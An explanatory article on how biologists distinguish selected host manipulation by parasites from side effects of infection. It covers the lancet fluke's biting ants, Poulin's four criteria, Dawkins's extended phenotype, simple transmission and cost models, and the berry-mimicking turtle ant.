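# Host manipulation by parasites: how biologists tell selected manipulation from a side effect, and what the test says about AI

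## What it means for a parasite to manipulate its host

Many parasites change how the animals they live in behave or look, and some of these changes help the parasite spread. Biologists call this host manipulation. The textbook example is the lancet liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, a small flatworm that spends part of its early life inside an ant and its adult life in the liver of a sheep, deer or other grazing mammal. On a cool evening, an infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a blade of grass, locks its jaws on it and stays there until the air warms up. A sheep that eats the grass also eats the ant, which brings the fluke into the only kind of animal in which it can breed.

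The life cycle runs through three animals. Adult flukes lay eggs in a mammal's bile ducts, and the eggs leave in its dung. Land snails eat the dung, and the larvae multiply inside the snail for three to four months. *Chronic Wasting Due to Liver and Rumen Flukes in Sheep* reports that more than a hundred snail species can carry them. The snail expels the larvae in balls of slime, which ants eat. Most of the larvae then form cysts in the ant's abdomen, but one or a few move to the suboesophageal ganglion, a nerve centre in the head that controls the jaws. Once a mammal swallows the ant, the larvae leave their cysts, travel to the bile ducts, mature and lay eggs. Parasitologists call the mammal the definitive host, because the parasite reproduces sexually there, and they call the snail and the ant intermediate hosts. When a parasite reaches a new host because that host eats the old one, the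 process is called trophic transmission.

Success in such a cycle is measured by fitness, the expected number of offspring or gene copies an organism leaves. A larva in an ant leaves none unless a suitable mammal eats the ant, which is unlikely on any one evening. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023) argue in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature* that the larva's prospects therefore depend on how long the ant lives as well as on how exposed it is. Suppose an infected ant has a chance *p* each day of being eaten by a grazing mammal and a chance *m* of dying some other way. Its larvae then reach a mammal with probability *p*/(*p* + *m*). If *p* is 1 per cent and *m* is 4 per cent (invented figures), the larvae of one ant in five reach a mammal. Doubling *p* raises that to one in three, but if the extra exposure also doubles *m*, through more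 deaths from heat and unsuitable predators, it falls back to one in five.

In a Danish forest, the two biologists found that infected ants behaved much as we would expect from this arithmetic. They counted 1,264 biting ants over 13 days and glued numbered tags to 172 of them. Temperature predicted biting better than humidity, time of day or the height of the sun. Each extra degree lowered the odds that an ant was biting by about a tenth. On warm days the ants let go and bit again several times. On cool days in early autumn up to a third held on all day, and of 30 tagged ants biting one evening, 29 were in the same spot the next morning. Dissection revealed fluke larvae in 97 per cent of 174 biting ants and in none of 80 ants taken at random from the nests.

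### Three explanations for a biting ant

This does not yet explain why the ant bites. In *An overview of parasite-induced behavioral alterations*, Janice Moore (2013) recalls that most researchers in the 1980s classified the odd behaviour of infected animals as adaptive for the parasite, adaptive for the host, or a side effect of illness. Each explanation implies a different evolutionary history and, in the fluke's case, leads to different predictions.

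If natural selection on flukes produced the biting, flukes must once have differed, by inheritance, in what they did inside ants. Those whose ants ended up in mammals more often left more offspring, and their way of developing spread. In that case, grazing mammals should swallow biting ants more often than other ants, the biting should coincide with the hours when mammals feed, and it should not begin before the larvae in the abdomen reach the infective stage, when they can survive in a mammal. The Danish timing fits well enough. Ants bit mostly early and late in the day, when roe deer are active, and let go before the heat that might kill them and the larvae. Gasque and Fredensborg propose that the sensitivity to temperature is an adaptation both for getting the larvae eaten by grazers and for avoiding the heat, but they did not measure grazing. In October 2026, *Ant brain metabolomics reveals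 contrasting purine and amine dynamics* (Li, Goater and Wasmuth 2026) still described the higher rate of ingestion by mammals as something that researchers presume.

A host response is a change that evolved because it helps the infected animal or its kin. Moore's examples include behavioural fever, in which a sick animal moves somewhere warm and the heat harms the parasite, and the opposite, behavioural chills, found in some hosts of trematodes (the class of flatworms that includes flukes). If climbing is a host response, infected ants that climb should outlive infected ants that are prevented from climbing, or their colonies should do better. A benefit to the colony seems unlikely, because ants catch the fluke from snail slime and not from nestmates, so an infected ant's absence protects nobody, and it returns to the nest as soon as the day warms anyway. A benefit from chilling is more plausible,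 since a night on a grass stem is cold and cold might slow the larvae. But an ant can cool down without clamping its jaws shut, and while it hangs there it neither feeds nor defends itself.

If the biting is a by-product of infection, it was never favoured for its effect on the fluke's spread, and any extra transmission is luck. It should then depend on where the larva sits and what it damages, and it need not match the habits of grazing mammals or the readiness of the larvae. Gasque and Fredensborg mention a plausible mechanism, in which the larva presses on the nerves of the jaw or inflames the tissue around them, with the effect showing only in the cold. Li and colleagues add that an attached ant looks much like a sleeping one, since many wasps and bees spend the night attached to plants in the same way. They found 190 per cent more adenosine, a substance that regulates sleep in insects,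 in the brains of attached infected ants than in those of uninfected ants under the same conditions. The adenosine could trigger the biting, but it could equally result from hours without food or movement, and their comparison cannot distinguish these explanations.

In *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues (2018) imaged the fluke larva in the ant's head. They treat ignorance of such mechanisms as the main obstacle to telling mere sickness from changes that help the parasite reproduce. Knowing the mechanism would help, but it would not settle the matter alone. Even if simple pressure on a nerve closes the jaws, selection may have favoured the larvae that lodge against that nerve. The by-product account has most trouble explaining why one or a few larvae go to the head while most stay in the abdomen. Gasque and Fredensborg interpret the migration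 as altruism that evolved through kin selection, in which the larva in the head gives up its own prospects and its relatives in the abdomen gain.

The three categories can overlap. Many infected insects climb before they die, which biologists call summit disease. Moore points out that climbing can warm the insect and so fight the infection, expose it to predators, or scatter the parasite's spores on the wind. Whether the climb benefits the host or the parasite depends on the parasite. In houseflies infected with the fungus *Entomophthora muscae*, the flies' movements first benefit the fly and later the fungus. During the first three days, the flies move to warm places, where enough heat kills the fungus. Flies that aren't cured this way later move to cool places, which favour spore formation.

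### What the definition requires

In a 2010 review, Robert Poulin, a parasitologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, defined host manipulation as a parasite altering its host's behaviour or other traits in a way that raises the parasite's fitness. Thomas, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts*, also require that natural selection favoured the change because it improves transmission, so that a gene in the parasite has effects on another animal's body. Accidental by-products do not count. The difference matters in borderline cases. If mammals do eat more biting ants, the fluke meets Poulin's definition even if the biting began and remains an accident of where a larva lodges. The stricter definition also requires evidence that the biting spread or persisted because it led mammals to eat more of the ants.

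Poulin grouped manipulating parasites by four routes of transmission. Some benefit when the next host eats the current one. The trematode *Microphallus papillorobustus*, for example, settles in the brain of a small crustacean, which then swims up towards the light, where water birds catch it. Others benefit when the host moves to another habitat. A cricket carrying a mature hairworm jumps into water, where the worm emerges to breed. Parasites that travel in biting insects benefit from extra bites. *Leishmania* blocks a valve in the gut of the sand fly, so the fly can't feed properly and probes the skin repeatedly. The fourth group is parasitoids, insects whose larvae grow inside another animal and usually kill it. Some leave the host alive long enough for it to guard their pupae.

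In biology, manipulation requires that infection cause a change in the host and that this change affect how many descendants the parasite leaves. The term doesn't imply mental states, though the field's talk of puppeteers and zombies can suggest otherwise. A fluke larva has no plan for the ant it infects and no concept of sheep. Where the change is an adaptation, selection has fitted it, without foresight and over many generations, to its effect on the parasite's descendants.

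Harm to the host is not part of the definition. Thomas and colleagues call manipulation "nonetheless harmful to the host", which is clearly true for an ant that gets swallowed, but their list includes the rat tapeworm *Hymenolepis diminuta*, which lengthens the life of the beetle that carries its larvae. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *m* and gives a rat more days in which to eat the beetle. It is doubtful that the beetle benefits. Moore cites experiments by Webb and Hurd showing that infected females of the same beetle species lay fewer eggs, because the larval tapeworm produces a substance that blocks the uptake of yolk protein. A longer life with fewer offspring may well be a net loss of fitness. Either way, the example counts as manipulation, provided that the tapeworm benefits.

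### From blue shrimps to demands for proof

Naturalists suspected that parasites manipulate their hosts long before anyone tested the idea. In 1853, before anyone had worked out the life cycle of any trematode, the German zoologist Siebold wondered whether the pulsating tentacles of snails infected with the trematode *Leucochloridium* attract predators. Field evidence came a century later, when van Dobben reported in 1952 that cormorants, definitive hosts of the tapeworm *Ligula*, often caught infected fish, whereas fishermen catching the same species were more likely to land healthy ones.

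The modern study of host manipulation dates from 1972, when two papers described infected *Gammarus lacustris*, a freshwater amphipod (a small shrimp-like crustacean). *Effects of Polymorphus (Acanthocephala) on Colour and Behaviour of Gammarus lacustris* (Hindsbo, 1972) describes 1,420 of them collected from two Danish ponds. About one in twenty was blue instead of brown. Every blue one carried larvae of *Polymorphus*, a thorny-headed worm, compared with 3.9 per cent of the brown ones. The association is very strong, but the percentages also imply that about fifty infected animals, roughly two in five, were brown. The same year, John Holmes and William Bethel described amphipods of this species that carried a related worm. The infected animals swam towards light and, when disturbed, skimmed along the surface or clung to floating objects. Bethel and Holmes later showed in the laboratory that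 ducks, the worm's definitive hosts, ate more of the infected animals. *Host Manipulation by Parasites* (Poulin and Maure, 2015) credits Holmes and Bethel's 1972 paper with founding the field, because it treated such changes as adaptations of the parasite.

For nearly two decades most researchers added examples of apparent manipulation. Thomas and colleagues concede that early researchers tended to accept any behavioural change in an infected animal as good for the parasite without testing the alternatives. Moore and the ecologist Nicholas Gotelli objected in 1990, and Poulin followed in 1995 with *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*. Researchers still ask the questions that came out of these two papers. Does the change benefit the parasite, or is it an accident of infection? Does it instead help the host limit the damage? Did it evolve in the present pair of species,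 or did the parasite inherit it from an ancestor, in which case it may no longer be useful? Poulin complained that authors applied the word "adaptation" by intuition, and he set four conditions that a change should meet before anyone calls it an adaptation. His survey found few examples that met more than two. Most of the reported changes were simple increases or decreases in something the animal already did.

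Poulin (2000), in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, collected 137 comparisons of infected with uninfected animals and found that the reported differences had shrunk over the years. The decline appeared only for parasites that spread by trophic transmission, in which the next host eats the current one, and these were the cases where researchers had a reason to expect manipulation. Some of the decline may reflect a reluctance to publish weak results while the idea was new. Some may also have occurred because the early work was on *Polymorphus* and its relatives, which are unusually strong manipulators, so almost any parasite studied later was likely to show a weaker effect.

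Moore, one of the critics of 1990, argues that scepticism should not mean assuming a side effect until someone proves otherwise. She says pathology had become the explanation researchers used when they could find no other, and that it needs evidence like any other explanation. Her example is the beetles, whose lower fertility looked like plain sickness until Webb and Hurd found the substance the tapeworm produces.

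Researchers have been slow to gather either kind of evidence. Poulin and Maure counted 138 combinations of host and parasitic worm that had been studied for manipulation through trophic transmission. Researchers had run predation tests, which check whether the definitive host eats more of the infected animals, on only 26 of them. Infecting hosts experimentally can rule out the possibility that animals that already behave oddly catch more parasites. The share of studies that did this rose to about half in the 1990s and then fell below a tenth.

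## The extended phenotype: how selection can act on another animal's behaviour

On the stricter definition of host manipulation, one organism shows a trait that selection on a different organism produced. In *The Extended Phenotype*, the zoologist Richard Dawkins (1982) explained how this can happen. An organism's phenotype is its set of traits, including its behaviour, and genes affect it through long chains of events. A gene's sequence determines a protein, the protein alters a cell's chemistry, and differences between cells add up to a different leg, nerve or habit. An allele, or version of a gene, becomes more common when the effects at the end of its chain help it leave more copies in the next generation than rival alleles do. This is true however long the chain is and whatever material it runs through.

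Dawkins applied the point first to things that animals build. A caddisfly larva glues small stones into a tube around its soft body. If larvae differ genetically in how they choose or place the stones, and sturdier tubes help more larvae survive, selection shapes the tube just as it shapes the larva's legs, even though the stones contain no genes.

A gene's extended phenotype can include another animal's body as well as stones. Dawkins's example, which he returned to in *The Long Reach of the Gene*, a chapter he added to *The Selfish Gene* in 1989, is a fluke that thickens the shell of its snail. A thick shell protects the snail but uses material that could have gone into eggs, and selection on snails should already have found the best balance for snails. The fluke benefits from the snail's survival but not from its eggs. A fluke allele that makes the shell thicker than is best for the snail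 can therefore spread, and the shell is then partly a trait of the fluke. Genes can also influence another animal without physical contact. A cuckoo nestling's gaping mouth stimulates its foster parents to feed it, so the cuckoo's genes influence the foster parents' behaviour.

This is now textbook material. *Frozen Evolution*, an online textbook, states the general result that an allele can become fixed, meaning it replaces all its rivals, because of what it does to members of another species.

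### What has to be true of the parasites

Selection on parasites can shape a host's behaviour only if the parasites differ genetically, those differences change the host's behaviour, and the change in behaviour affects how many descendants the parasites leave. If ants bite for longer only because the evening is colder, their flukes pass on nothing that would lengthen the biting in the next generation. If the flukes' genes cause the difference but sheep swallow long-biting and short-biting ants equally often, neither kind of fluke gains on the other.

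These conditions apply to the past. An allele that replaced its rivals long ago leaves no variation today, so a lack of variation among living parasites isn't evidence against the idea. Where variation remains, the idea can be tested. Hafer‐Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, cites work showing that manipulation differs between populations of one parasite species and changes quickly when experimenters select for it (helminths are parasitic worms).

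Calling a host's behaviour an extended phenotype is a hypothesis about its history, and Poulin and Thomas (1999) consider extended phenotypes hard to distinguish from side effects or host responses. The question is open even in the famous case of the cricket that jumps into water when it carries a mature hairworm. Cloutier (2013), reviewing a book of essays on host manipulation, suggests that the cricket may be bathing to get rid of the worm, since it can survive the plunge. If he is right, selection acted on genetic differences between crickets rather than between worms. Everyone agrees that the worm benefits from reaching water, but that is compatible with both histories.

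Finding a parasite gene that changes the host would not show that selection favoured the gene because of that change. A bacterial gene for a toxin may give a patient a fever, an effect outside the bacterium's body, yet selection may have favoured the toxin for something else it does, such as killing competing bacteria. The fever would then be a correlated response, a change that came along with the trait under selection.

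### How a parasite's genes reach the host's behaviour

A gene in a worm or fungus can affect a host animal's muscles only indirectly. The parasite may secrete effectors, which are molecules that change the host's cells or behaviour, or it may damage the host, press on its tissues or take its nutrients. All of these act through the host's nerves, hormones and immune signals, which evolved for other purposes.

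Some of the clearest evidence comes from galls, growths that plants produce around insect larvae and that feed and shelter them. Darwin wrote that he could not explain by natural selection a structure made for the good of another species. Cloutier reports that related gall insects induce similar galls on different plants, while different insects induce different galls on the same plant. A gall's form therefore follows the insect's ancestry, as we would expect if the insect's genes control the form and the plant supplies the tissue.

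Such genetic control had already been shown for animal behaviour, though Cloutier thought it had not. In 2011 Kelli Hoover and colleagues reported an experiment on a virus that infects spongy moth caterpillars. Infected caterpillars climb before they die, and their bodies then liquefy and shower virus onto the leaves below. When the researchers deleted a single gene, *egt*, from the virus, the caterpillars died lower down, and restoring the gene made them die high up again. The gene codes for an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone, so the virus interferes with one step in the caterpillar's own hormonal control of its behaviour.

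A parasite may need to do even less if the host already responds to infection in a way that helps it spread. Many animals make up for the losses that a parasite causes by feeding more or mating sooner, both of which can spread the parasite. In a chapter that Cloutier summarises, Frédéric Thomas, Thierry Rigaud and Jacques Brodeur compare this route with the more familiar one, in which the parasite starts the change. The first parasites probably arrived in their hosts by accident, without special equipment, so Cloutier finds it more likely that manipulation often began with a host response. Selection on parasites could then have strengthened the trigger. In such a case, the response evolved because it helped hosts and the triggering evolved because it helped parasites, so both benefits help explain the behaviour.

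Parasites can also act through the immune system. Infection causes immune cells to release cytokines, signalling proteins that also alter the brain and make a sick animal tired or irritable. A parasite that changes cytokine levels can therefore change behaviour without entering the brain. Cloutier doubts that this explains much. Parasites can shift an animal's general state through cytokines, dopamine or serotonin, but nobody had shown how such a shift would steer a cricket towards a pond.

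### Why hosts do not always evolve resistance

A host that dies because a parasite changed its behaviour loses all its future offspring, so selection on hosts should favour resistance. The strength of this selection depends on how many hosts meet the parasite. Suppose 2 per cent of hosts become infected, and the change in behaviour reduces each one's offspring by 60 per cent (invented figures). An allele that blocks the change completely then increases an average host's reproduction by 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2 per cent. If the allele works by dulling the response to a hormone that every host needs, it may easily reduce reproduction by more than that, in which case selection will remove it.

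The parasite's side of the contest is different, because all its ancestors lived in a host and got out again. Dawkins called this kind of asymmetry the life/dinner principle, after the rabbit that runs for its life from a fox that runs only for its dinner. In *The Long Reach of the Gene* he applies it to the cuckoo. A cuckoo nestling that fails to get food dies, while foster parents that fail to notice the cuckoo usually lose one brood.

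Some parasites weaken selection on their hosts further. The barnacle *Sacculina* castrates the crabs it infects, so they cannot pass on any resistance they show afterwards. Selection can still favour crabs that avoid infection, or that fight it off before they lose the ability to breed.

The conflict shrinks when the parasite is passed on by the same route as the host's genes. A parasite that travels only in the host's eggs does best when the host lays many healthy eggs, so selection on it favours much the same things as selection on the host. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium of insects and other arthropods, is passed on through eggs but not sperm. In some hosts it turns genetic males into functional females, which helps the bacterium spread but distorts the host's sex ratio.

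Hosts can evolve in response to manipulation, given the right variation. Hafer‐Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, bred copepods, tiny crustaceans, for resistance or susceptibility to manipulation by a tapeworm that first makes them less active and later more active. The lines diverged as intended, but part of the difference seemed to come from the copepods' baseline activity. The resistant copepods may therefore have become harder to manipulate mainly by changing their ordinary behaviour, which could have disadvantages outside the laboratory.

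### A model of transmission by predation

Whether a change in behaviour helps a parasite depends on what eats the host. The earlier calculation for the lancet fluke combined all deaths that do not transmit the parasite, but it helps to separate them. Let *a* be the rate at which suitable predators eat infected hosts, *b* the rate at which dead-end predators, in which the parasite cannot live, eat them, and *d* the rate of death from everything else, such as cold or starvation. If the rates stay constant and the parasite is ready to infect its next host, an infected host lives on average for 1/(*a* + *b* + *d*) units of time. Suitable predators catch it at rate *a* throughout, so the parasite's chance of transmission is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*).

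If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *d* = 5, the chance is 1/10. The table shows what happens when the parasite makes its host easier to catch.

| Effect on the host | *a* | *b* | *d* | Chance of transmission | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.10 | – |
| Both kinds of predator catch it twice as often | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.133 | 25% |
| Only suitable predators catch it twice as often | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.182 | 45% |
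| Both kinds catch it thirty times as often | 30 | 120 | 5 | 0.194 | 48% |
| Only suitable predators catch it thirty times as often | 30 | 4 | 5 | 0.769 | 87% |

In the second row the change is crude. Dead-end predators still take four hosts for every one that a suitable predator takes, and the host's average life falls by a third. The parasite gains anyway, because predators now eat some hosts that would have died of cold or hunger, and one in five of those predators is suitable. The whole gain comes from these hosts, so if *d* is zero, the parasite's chance of reaching a suitable predator is the same before the change (1/5) as after it (2/10). However strongly crude manipulation exposes the host, it cannot raise that chance above *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.20 here.

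Manipulation can improve transmission even when it helps dead-end predators more than suitable ones. If the parasite multiplies *a* by *k* and *b* by *j*, transmission improves whenever *j* is less than *k* + (*k* − 1)*d*/*b*. With the figures above and *k* = 2, *j* must be below 3.25. A parasite that doubles the rate at which suitable predators catch its host, and triples the rate for dead-end predators, therefore raises its chance of transmission from 1/10 to 2/19.

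A change in a host's behaviour can therefore be a parasite's adaptation even if it also exposes the host to other predators. That exposure counts against adaptation only where few hosts die of anything except predation. Seppälä, Valtonen and Benesh (2008), in *Host manipulation by parasites in the world of dead-end predators*, offered isopods, small crustaceans, to perch, in which their thorny-headed worm can breed, and to dragonfly larvae, in which it cannot. Both predators ate more of the infected isopods, though the difference was larger for perch. *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* (Jacquin and colleagues, 2014) describes amphipods whose altered behaviour was not specific to one predator but still led birds, the definitive hosts of *P. minutus*, to eat more of them.

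Biologists have to estimate *k* and *j* from predation itself, because behaviour predicts them poorly. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) describe killifish with trematode cysts on the brain. In an aquarium, infected fish made conspicuous movements about four times as often as healthy fish, but birds were about thirty times as likely to eat them. The last two rows of the table use that factor of thirty, with all other rates invented, and show that specificity matters far more when manipulation is strong.

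### What manipulation costs the parasite

Making and secreting effectors takes resources that a parasite could have put into growth. Suppose manipulation reduces the number of offspring a parasite produces after reaching its definitive host by a fraction *c*. Its expected number of offspring is then proportional to (1 − *c*) times its chance of transmission. The parasite does equally well with or without manipulation when *c* equals 1 minus the ratio of the old chance to the new one. This is 1 − 0.10/0.133, or 25 per cent, for the crude doubling and 1 − 0.10/0.182, or 45 per cent, for the specific doubling.

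Below those limits manipulation spreads, but more slowly the more it reduces the parasite's reproduction. Without any reduction, a parasite type that passes the crude doubling to all its offspring and starts as one in a hundred of the population gains a third on its rivals in each life cycle. It reaches half the population after about sixteen cycles. With a 20 per cent reduction it needs about seventy.

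A parasite that puts more effort into manipulation probably also gains more transmission from it. *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites* (Vickery and Poulin, 2009) builds this into a game-theory model, in which the best level of effort depends on what other parasites in the same host do. A lone parasite gives up a share *x* of its future reproduction to manipulate its host. It has a chance *p* of transmission without manipulation, called passive transmission, and its effort adds *ex*, where *e* is the efficiency of manipulation. Its fitness is (1 − *x*)(*p* + *ex*), which is highest at *x* = ½ − *p*/(2*e*). So a lone parasite should never give up more than half its reproduction, and it should give up nothing if *p* is at least as large as *e*. If *e* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.1, the best effort is 40 per cent, which raises fitness from 0.10 to 0.18. If *p* is 0.4, the best effort is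 10 per cent, which raises fitness only from 0.400 to 0.405.

A parasite that does nothing still reaches the predator if another one in the same host does the work, so unrelated parasites that share a host should each give up less. In the model, when passive transmission is negligible, four of them give up a fifth each, where one alone would give up half. Their combined effort is still larger, so the host changes more. Members of a single clone should each give up half however many there are, because a parasite's copies gain whatever it loses. Trematodes multiply asexually in snails, and several members of a clone often end up in the same next host. The lancet fluke differs from the model in that only the larva in the ant's head makes the sacrifice for the rest.

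Vickery and Poulin also found that competition for food inside the host lowers the best level of effort for a parasite to put into manipulation. This holds if crowding and manipulation each subtract from the same total, but if crowding removes a fixed fraction of whatever manipulation has left, it doesn't change the best level of effort. Biologists would need to measure which is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between parasites.

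### Predictions and data

Poulin argued in 1994 that selection should optimise manipulation, not maximise it. In his analysis, each parasite's optimal effort is higher when few parasites share a host, when infection is common, when the infected host or the parasite inside it is short-lived, when passive transmission is low, and when the parasite produces few offspring. The model above accounts for two of these. A short-lived host means a large *d*, which produces the gain from crude manipulation. High passive transmission limits the gain, because a parasite that already succeeds half the time can at most double its chances. Poulin noted in 2000 that his 1994 analysis and another from 1999 both implied that many parasites with complex life cycles should not manipulate their hosts.

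Later models predict that heavy predation by dead-end predators, in which the parasite cannot survive, should favour either no manipulation or manipulation aimed at the predator that is its next host. They also predict that a parasite too young to survive in its next host should make its present host harder to catch, because at that stage every predator is a dead end. Hammerschmidt, Koch and colleagues (2009), in *When to Go*, tested the prediction about timing with the same tapeworm that Hafer‐Hahmann used. Waiting longer in the copepod improves the worm's chance of establishing itself in the next host but gives the copepod more time to die. The copepod's behaviour switched from avoiding predators to attracting them when the worm reached about the age at which moving on gave it the highest fitness.

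Theory has done less well at predicting which parasites manipulate most. Hafer‐Hahmann pooled 207 studies of worms that spread when a predator eats their host, covering 82 kinds of parasite. The host's life span, size and place in the food chain did not clearly predict the strength of manipulation. Strong manipulators were also no smaller as adults, though they might be if manipulation used up resources for growth. If manipulation uses few resources, the break-even limits above rarely matter and even weak effects on transmission should spread.

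These null results are only moderate evidence against the models. A species' average life span is a poor guide to how many fish live in a particular stream, and predation may change faster than parasites can adapt to it. Some effects may also be hard to see in the field, since *When should the worm turn?* (2008), another game-theory analysis, found that a wide range of manipulation strategies can evolve. Hafer‐Hahmann found only one earlier study that compared populations to test the predicted role of predation. In that study, thorny-headed worms tended to change their amphipods' behaviour less in places with more fish, where an amphipod was presumably likely to be eaten anyway.

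## The four criteria for calling a behavioural change adaptive

To decide whether a particular change in an infected animal is manipulation, biologists still usually start with the four conditions in *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*. The change must be complex, and it must show signs of what Poulin called purposive design. It is more likely to be an adaptation if it arose independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites. Finally, researchers must have shown that it raises the fitness of the host or the parasite.

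Only the fitness criterion requires a direct measurement of benefit. Complexity, fit to a purpose and independent origin are circumstantial evidence that we would expect if selection had shaped the change and find surprising if it had not. The four criteria also do not establish who benefits. Poulin was asking whether a change was adaptive at all, and a good defence by the host could meet all four. A claim of manipulation therefore needs evidence that the parasite is the one that benefits.

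### Complexity

A change is complex when it consists of several distinct alterations that work together. Illness usually has blunter effects, such as making the host move less or eat more, so it is hard to attribute several separate alterations to chance when they all help the parasite in the same way. Thomas and colleagues (2010) point out that manipulative parasites usually alter several of a host's traits rather than one.

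The giant turtle ant, *Cephalotes atratus*, is one of the best examples. It lives in the rainforest canopy of Central and South America, where foragers bring home bird droppings and feed them to the larvae. A larva that swallows eggs of the roundworm *Myrmeconema neotropicum* becomes an infected adult, at first as black as its nestmates. The worms mate inside its gaster, the rounded rear part of the body, which turns bright red as their eggs mature. *Extended Phenotype: Nematodes Turn Ants into Bird-Dispersed Fruits* (Hughes, Kronauer and Boomsma, 2008) reports that the ant's behaviour has also changed by then. It holds the gaster up almost all the time, and it neither bites nor releases alarm scent when disturbed. The joint holding the gaster also weakens, so that pulling it off takes a fourteenth of the normal force. A fruit-eating bird could easily mistake the gaster for a berry, swallow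 it and drop the eggs near another colony. The bird only carries the eggs, since the worms breed in the ant.

Colour, posture, docility and a weak joint all make it easier for a bird to take the gaster, and Hughes and colleagues think the case can hardly be anything but an extended phenotype. But the parasite may not cause each of these changes separately. Verble, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Exoskeletal Thinning in Cephalotes atratus Ants*, measured the ants' outer covering, or cuticle, under an electron microscope. It was 23 per cent thinner on the gaster in infected ants than in healthy ones, but no different on the head. They suggest that the worm embryos erode the cuticle from inside, which lets light through and makes the gaster look red. If the same erosion weakens the joint, the colour and the weak joint have a single cause. The infected ants also weighed about a quarter less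 than healthy ones even without their gasters, so they could be docile because they are weak.

Verble and colleagues also report that ants of this species occasionally redden when they carry insect parasitoids, whose larvae gain nothing if a bird eats the ant. Redness can therefore arise as a by-product. The ant's raised gaster is harder to explain this way, as is the fact that the red deepens just as the eggs become infective and the ant starts to spend most of its time outside.

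The complexity condition can also make biologists miss manipulation. Heil (2016), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites: Cases, Patterns, and Remaining Doubts*, describes a sexually transmitted virus in crickets. Infected crickets are practically sterile, yet they show none of the usual signs of sickness and go on courting. If the virus suppresses the sickness, the manipulation prevents a change in behaviour, and a researcher who compares infected crickets with healthy ones may find almost no behavioural difference.

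### Fit to a purpose

Poulin used "purposive design" to mean that the change does what the parasite's transmission requires, when and where that is useful. A by-product would meet those requirements only by chance.

The match is convincing only if biologists predict it in advance. Suppose someone looking at an odd behaviour can think of ten ways it might help the parasite, each with an independent one in four chance of fitting the facts by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single prediction made in advance.

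For parasites that spread when another animal eats the host, the most useful prediction is that the host's behaviour should change only once the parasite is infective, because the parasite gains nothing if its host dies too early. *Polymorphus paradoxus*, the thorny-headed worm that Bethel and Holmes studied, fits this prediction well. They found that amphipods carrying one infective larva spent 88 per cent of their time in the bright part of a tank, clinging to plants, compared with 2 per cent for uninfected ones. According to Schutgens and colleagues (2015), the behaviour changed only in amphipods whose larvae were already infective.

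A prediction made in advance may be weak evidence even if it comes true. Suppose manipulation always appears in the parasite's infective stage, while a side effect is equally likely to appear in any of four developmental stages. Manipulation is then four times as likely as a side effect to appear in the infective stage. But the infective stage is normally the parasite's last in that host, when it is largest and does the most damage. If a side effect would therefore appear in that stage 80% of the time, manipulation is only 1.25 times as likely to appear there, and seeing the change in that stage is very little evidence of manipulation.

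Malaria shows how timing can mislead. Mosquitoes that carry immature malaria parasites are less attracted to people than healthy mosquitoes are. Once the parasites are infective, the mosquitoes become more attracted to people and bite more of them each night. Selection on the parasite should produce this pattern, but Lauren Cator and colleagues produced the same changes, including those in the mosquitoes' smell receptors, with heat-killed *E. coli*, which cannot have evolved to time a mosquito's bites. Cator's group later linked the behaviour to insulin signalling in the mosquito's gut, and Heil concludes that the mosquito's genes, not the parasite's, probably control it.

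The malaria parasite may still benefit from the extra bites. Selection could even have adjusted the parasite's rate of development to fit the mosquito's own schedule. The good fit would then result from an adaptation in the parasite, but the mosquito's behaviour would not be manipulation.

### Independent origin

When unrelated parasites with the same transmission problem cause the same change in host behaviour, biologists call it convergence. Convergence is evidence for selection because an accident of one parasite's anatomy is unlikely to happen again in an unrelated parasite.

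Hairworms and mermithids are the usual example of parasites that seem to have evolved similar manipulation independently. Hairworms form a phylum of their own, while mermithids are a family of roundworms. Both grow inside insects and other arthropods until they fill much of the host's body, then live as free adults in water or damp ground. Crickets carrying mature hairworms jump into water, and earwigs carrying the mermithid *Mermis nigrescens* also seek it out. Hairworms and roundworms are probably each other's closest relatives, but the two groups are unlikely to have inherited this manipulation from a common ancestor, because mermithids are only one branch of roundworms and most roundworms live freely or infect other kinds of host.

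A better reason for caution is that the similar behaviour may come from the hosts rather than the parasites. In 2004 Williams, Poulin and Sinclair reported that New Zealand beach hoppers, small crustaceans, had unusually concentrated body fluids when they carried mermithids. An animal in that state is in effect thirsty. If any large worm dries out its host, infected crickets and infected earwigs would both head for water even if selection on the worms had not favoured it. Biologists could test this with other parasites that take up as much room in the host and draw as heavily on its fluids but gain nothing from reaching water. If their hosts also enter water, convergence between hairworms and mermithids loses most of its value as evidence.

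Heil gives a similar pair. Ants infected with either the lancet fluke or an *Ophiocordyceps* fungus bite plants and hang on, though the two parasites are not closely related. This could be convergent evolution in the parasites, or ants' jaws and nerves may tend to respond this way to several kinds of attack.

Larger comparisons don't settle the matter either. In Hafer‐Hahmann's pooled data on parasitic worms, the parasites' family tree accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in how strongly they changed their hosts, and the hosts' family tree for 2.8 per cent. If worms had mostly inherited manipulation from a few ancestors, related worms should resemble each other more than that, so the result fits the view that manipulation arose many times. But 84 per cent of the variation was unexplained, and either noisy experiments or rapid evolution within each species after a single origin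 would hide a resemblance between relatives.

### A gain in fitness

Poulin and Maure call a predation test under realistic conditions the "acid test" of adaptive manipulation. Heil particularly admires a study by Clément Lagrue and colleagues, who compared a native host species with a related, recently arrived invader living in the same place. Infection raised transmission through the native host but not through the invader. The parasite had had time to adapt only to the native host, so the comparison tests for both a benefit and a history of selection.

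Few cases meet all four criteria, and the evidence was incomplete even for the elaborate change seen in berry ants. Yanoviak, Kaspari and colleagues (2008), in *Parasite-induced fruit mimicry in a tropical canopy ant*, concluded only that the ants' red gasters presumably attract birds. National Geographic (2008), in *Parasite Transforms Ants Into "Berries"*, reported that nobody had yet seen a bird eat an infected ant, although the worm's eggs had passed unharmed through a chicken.

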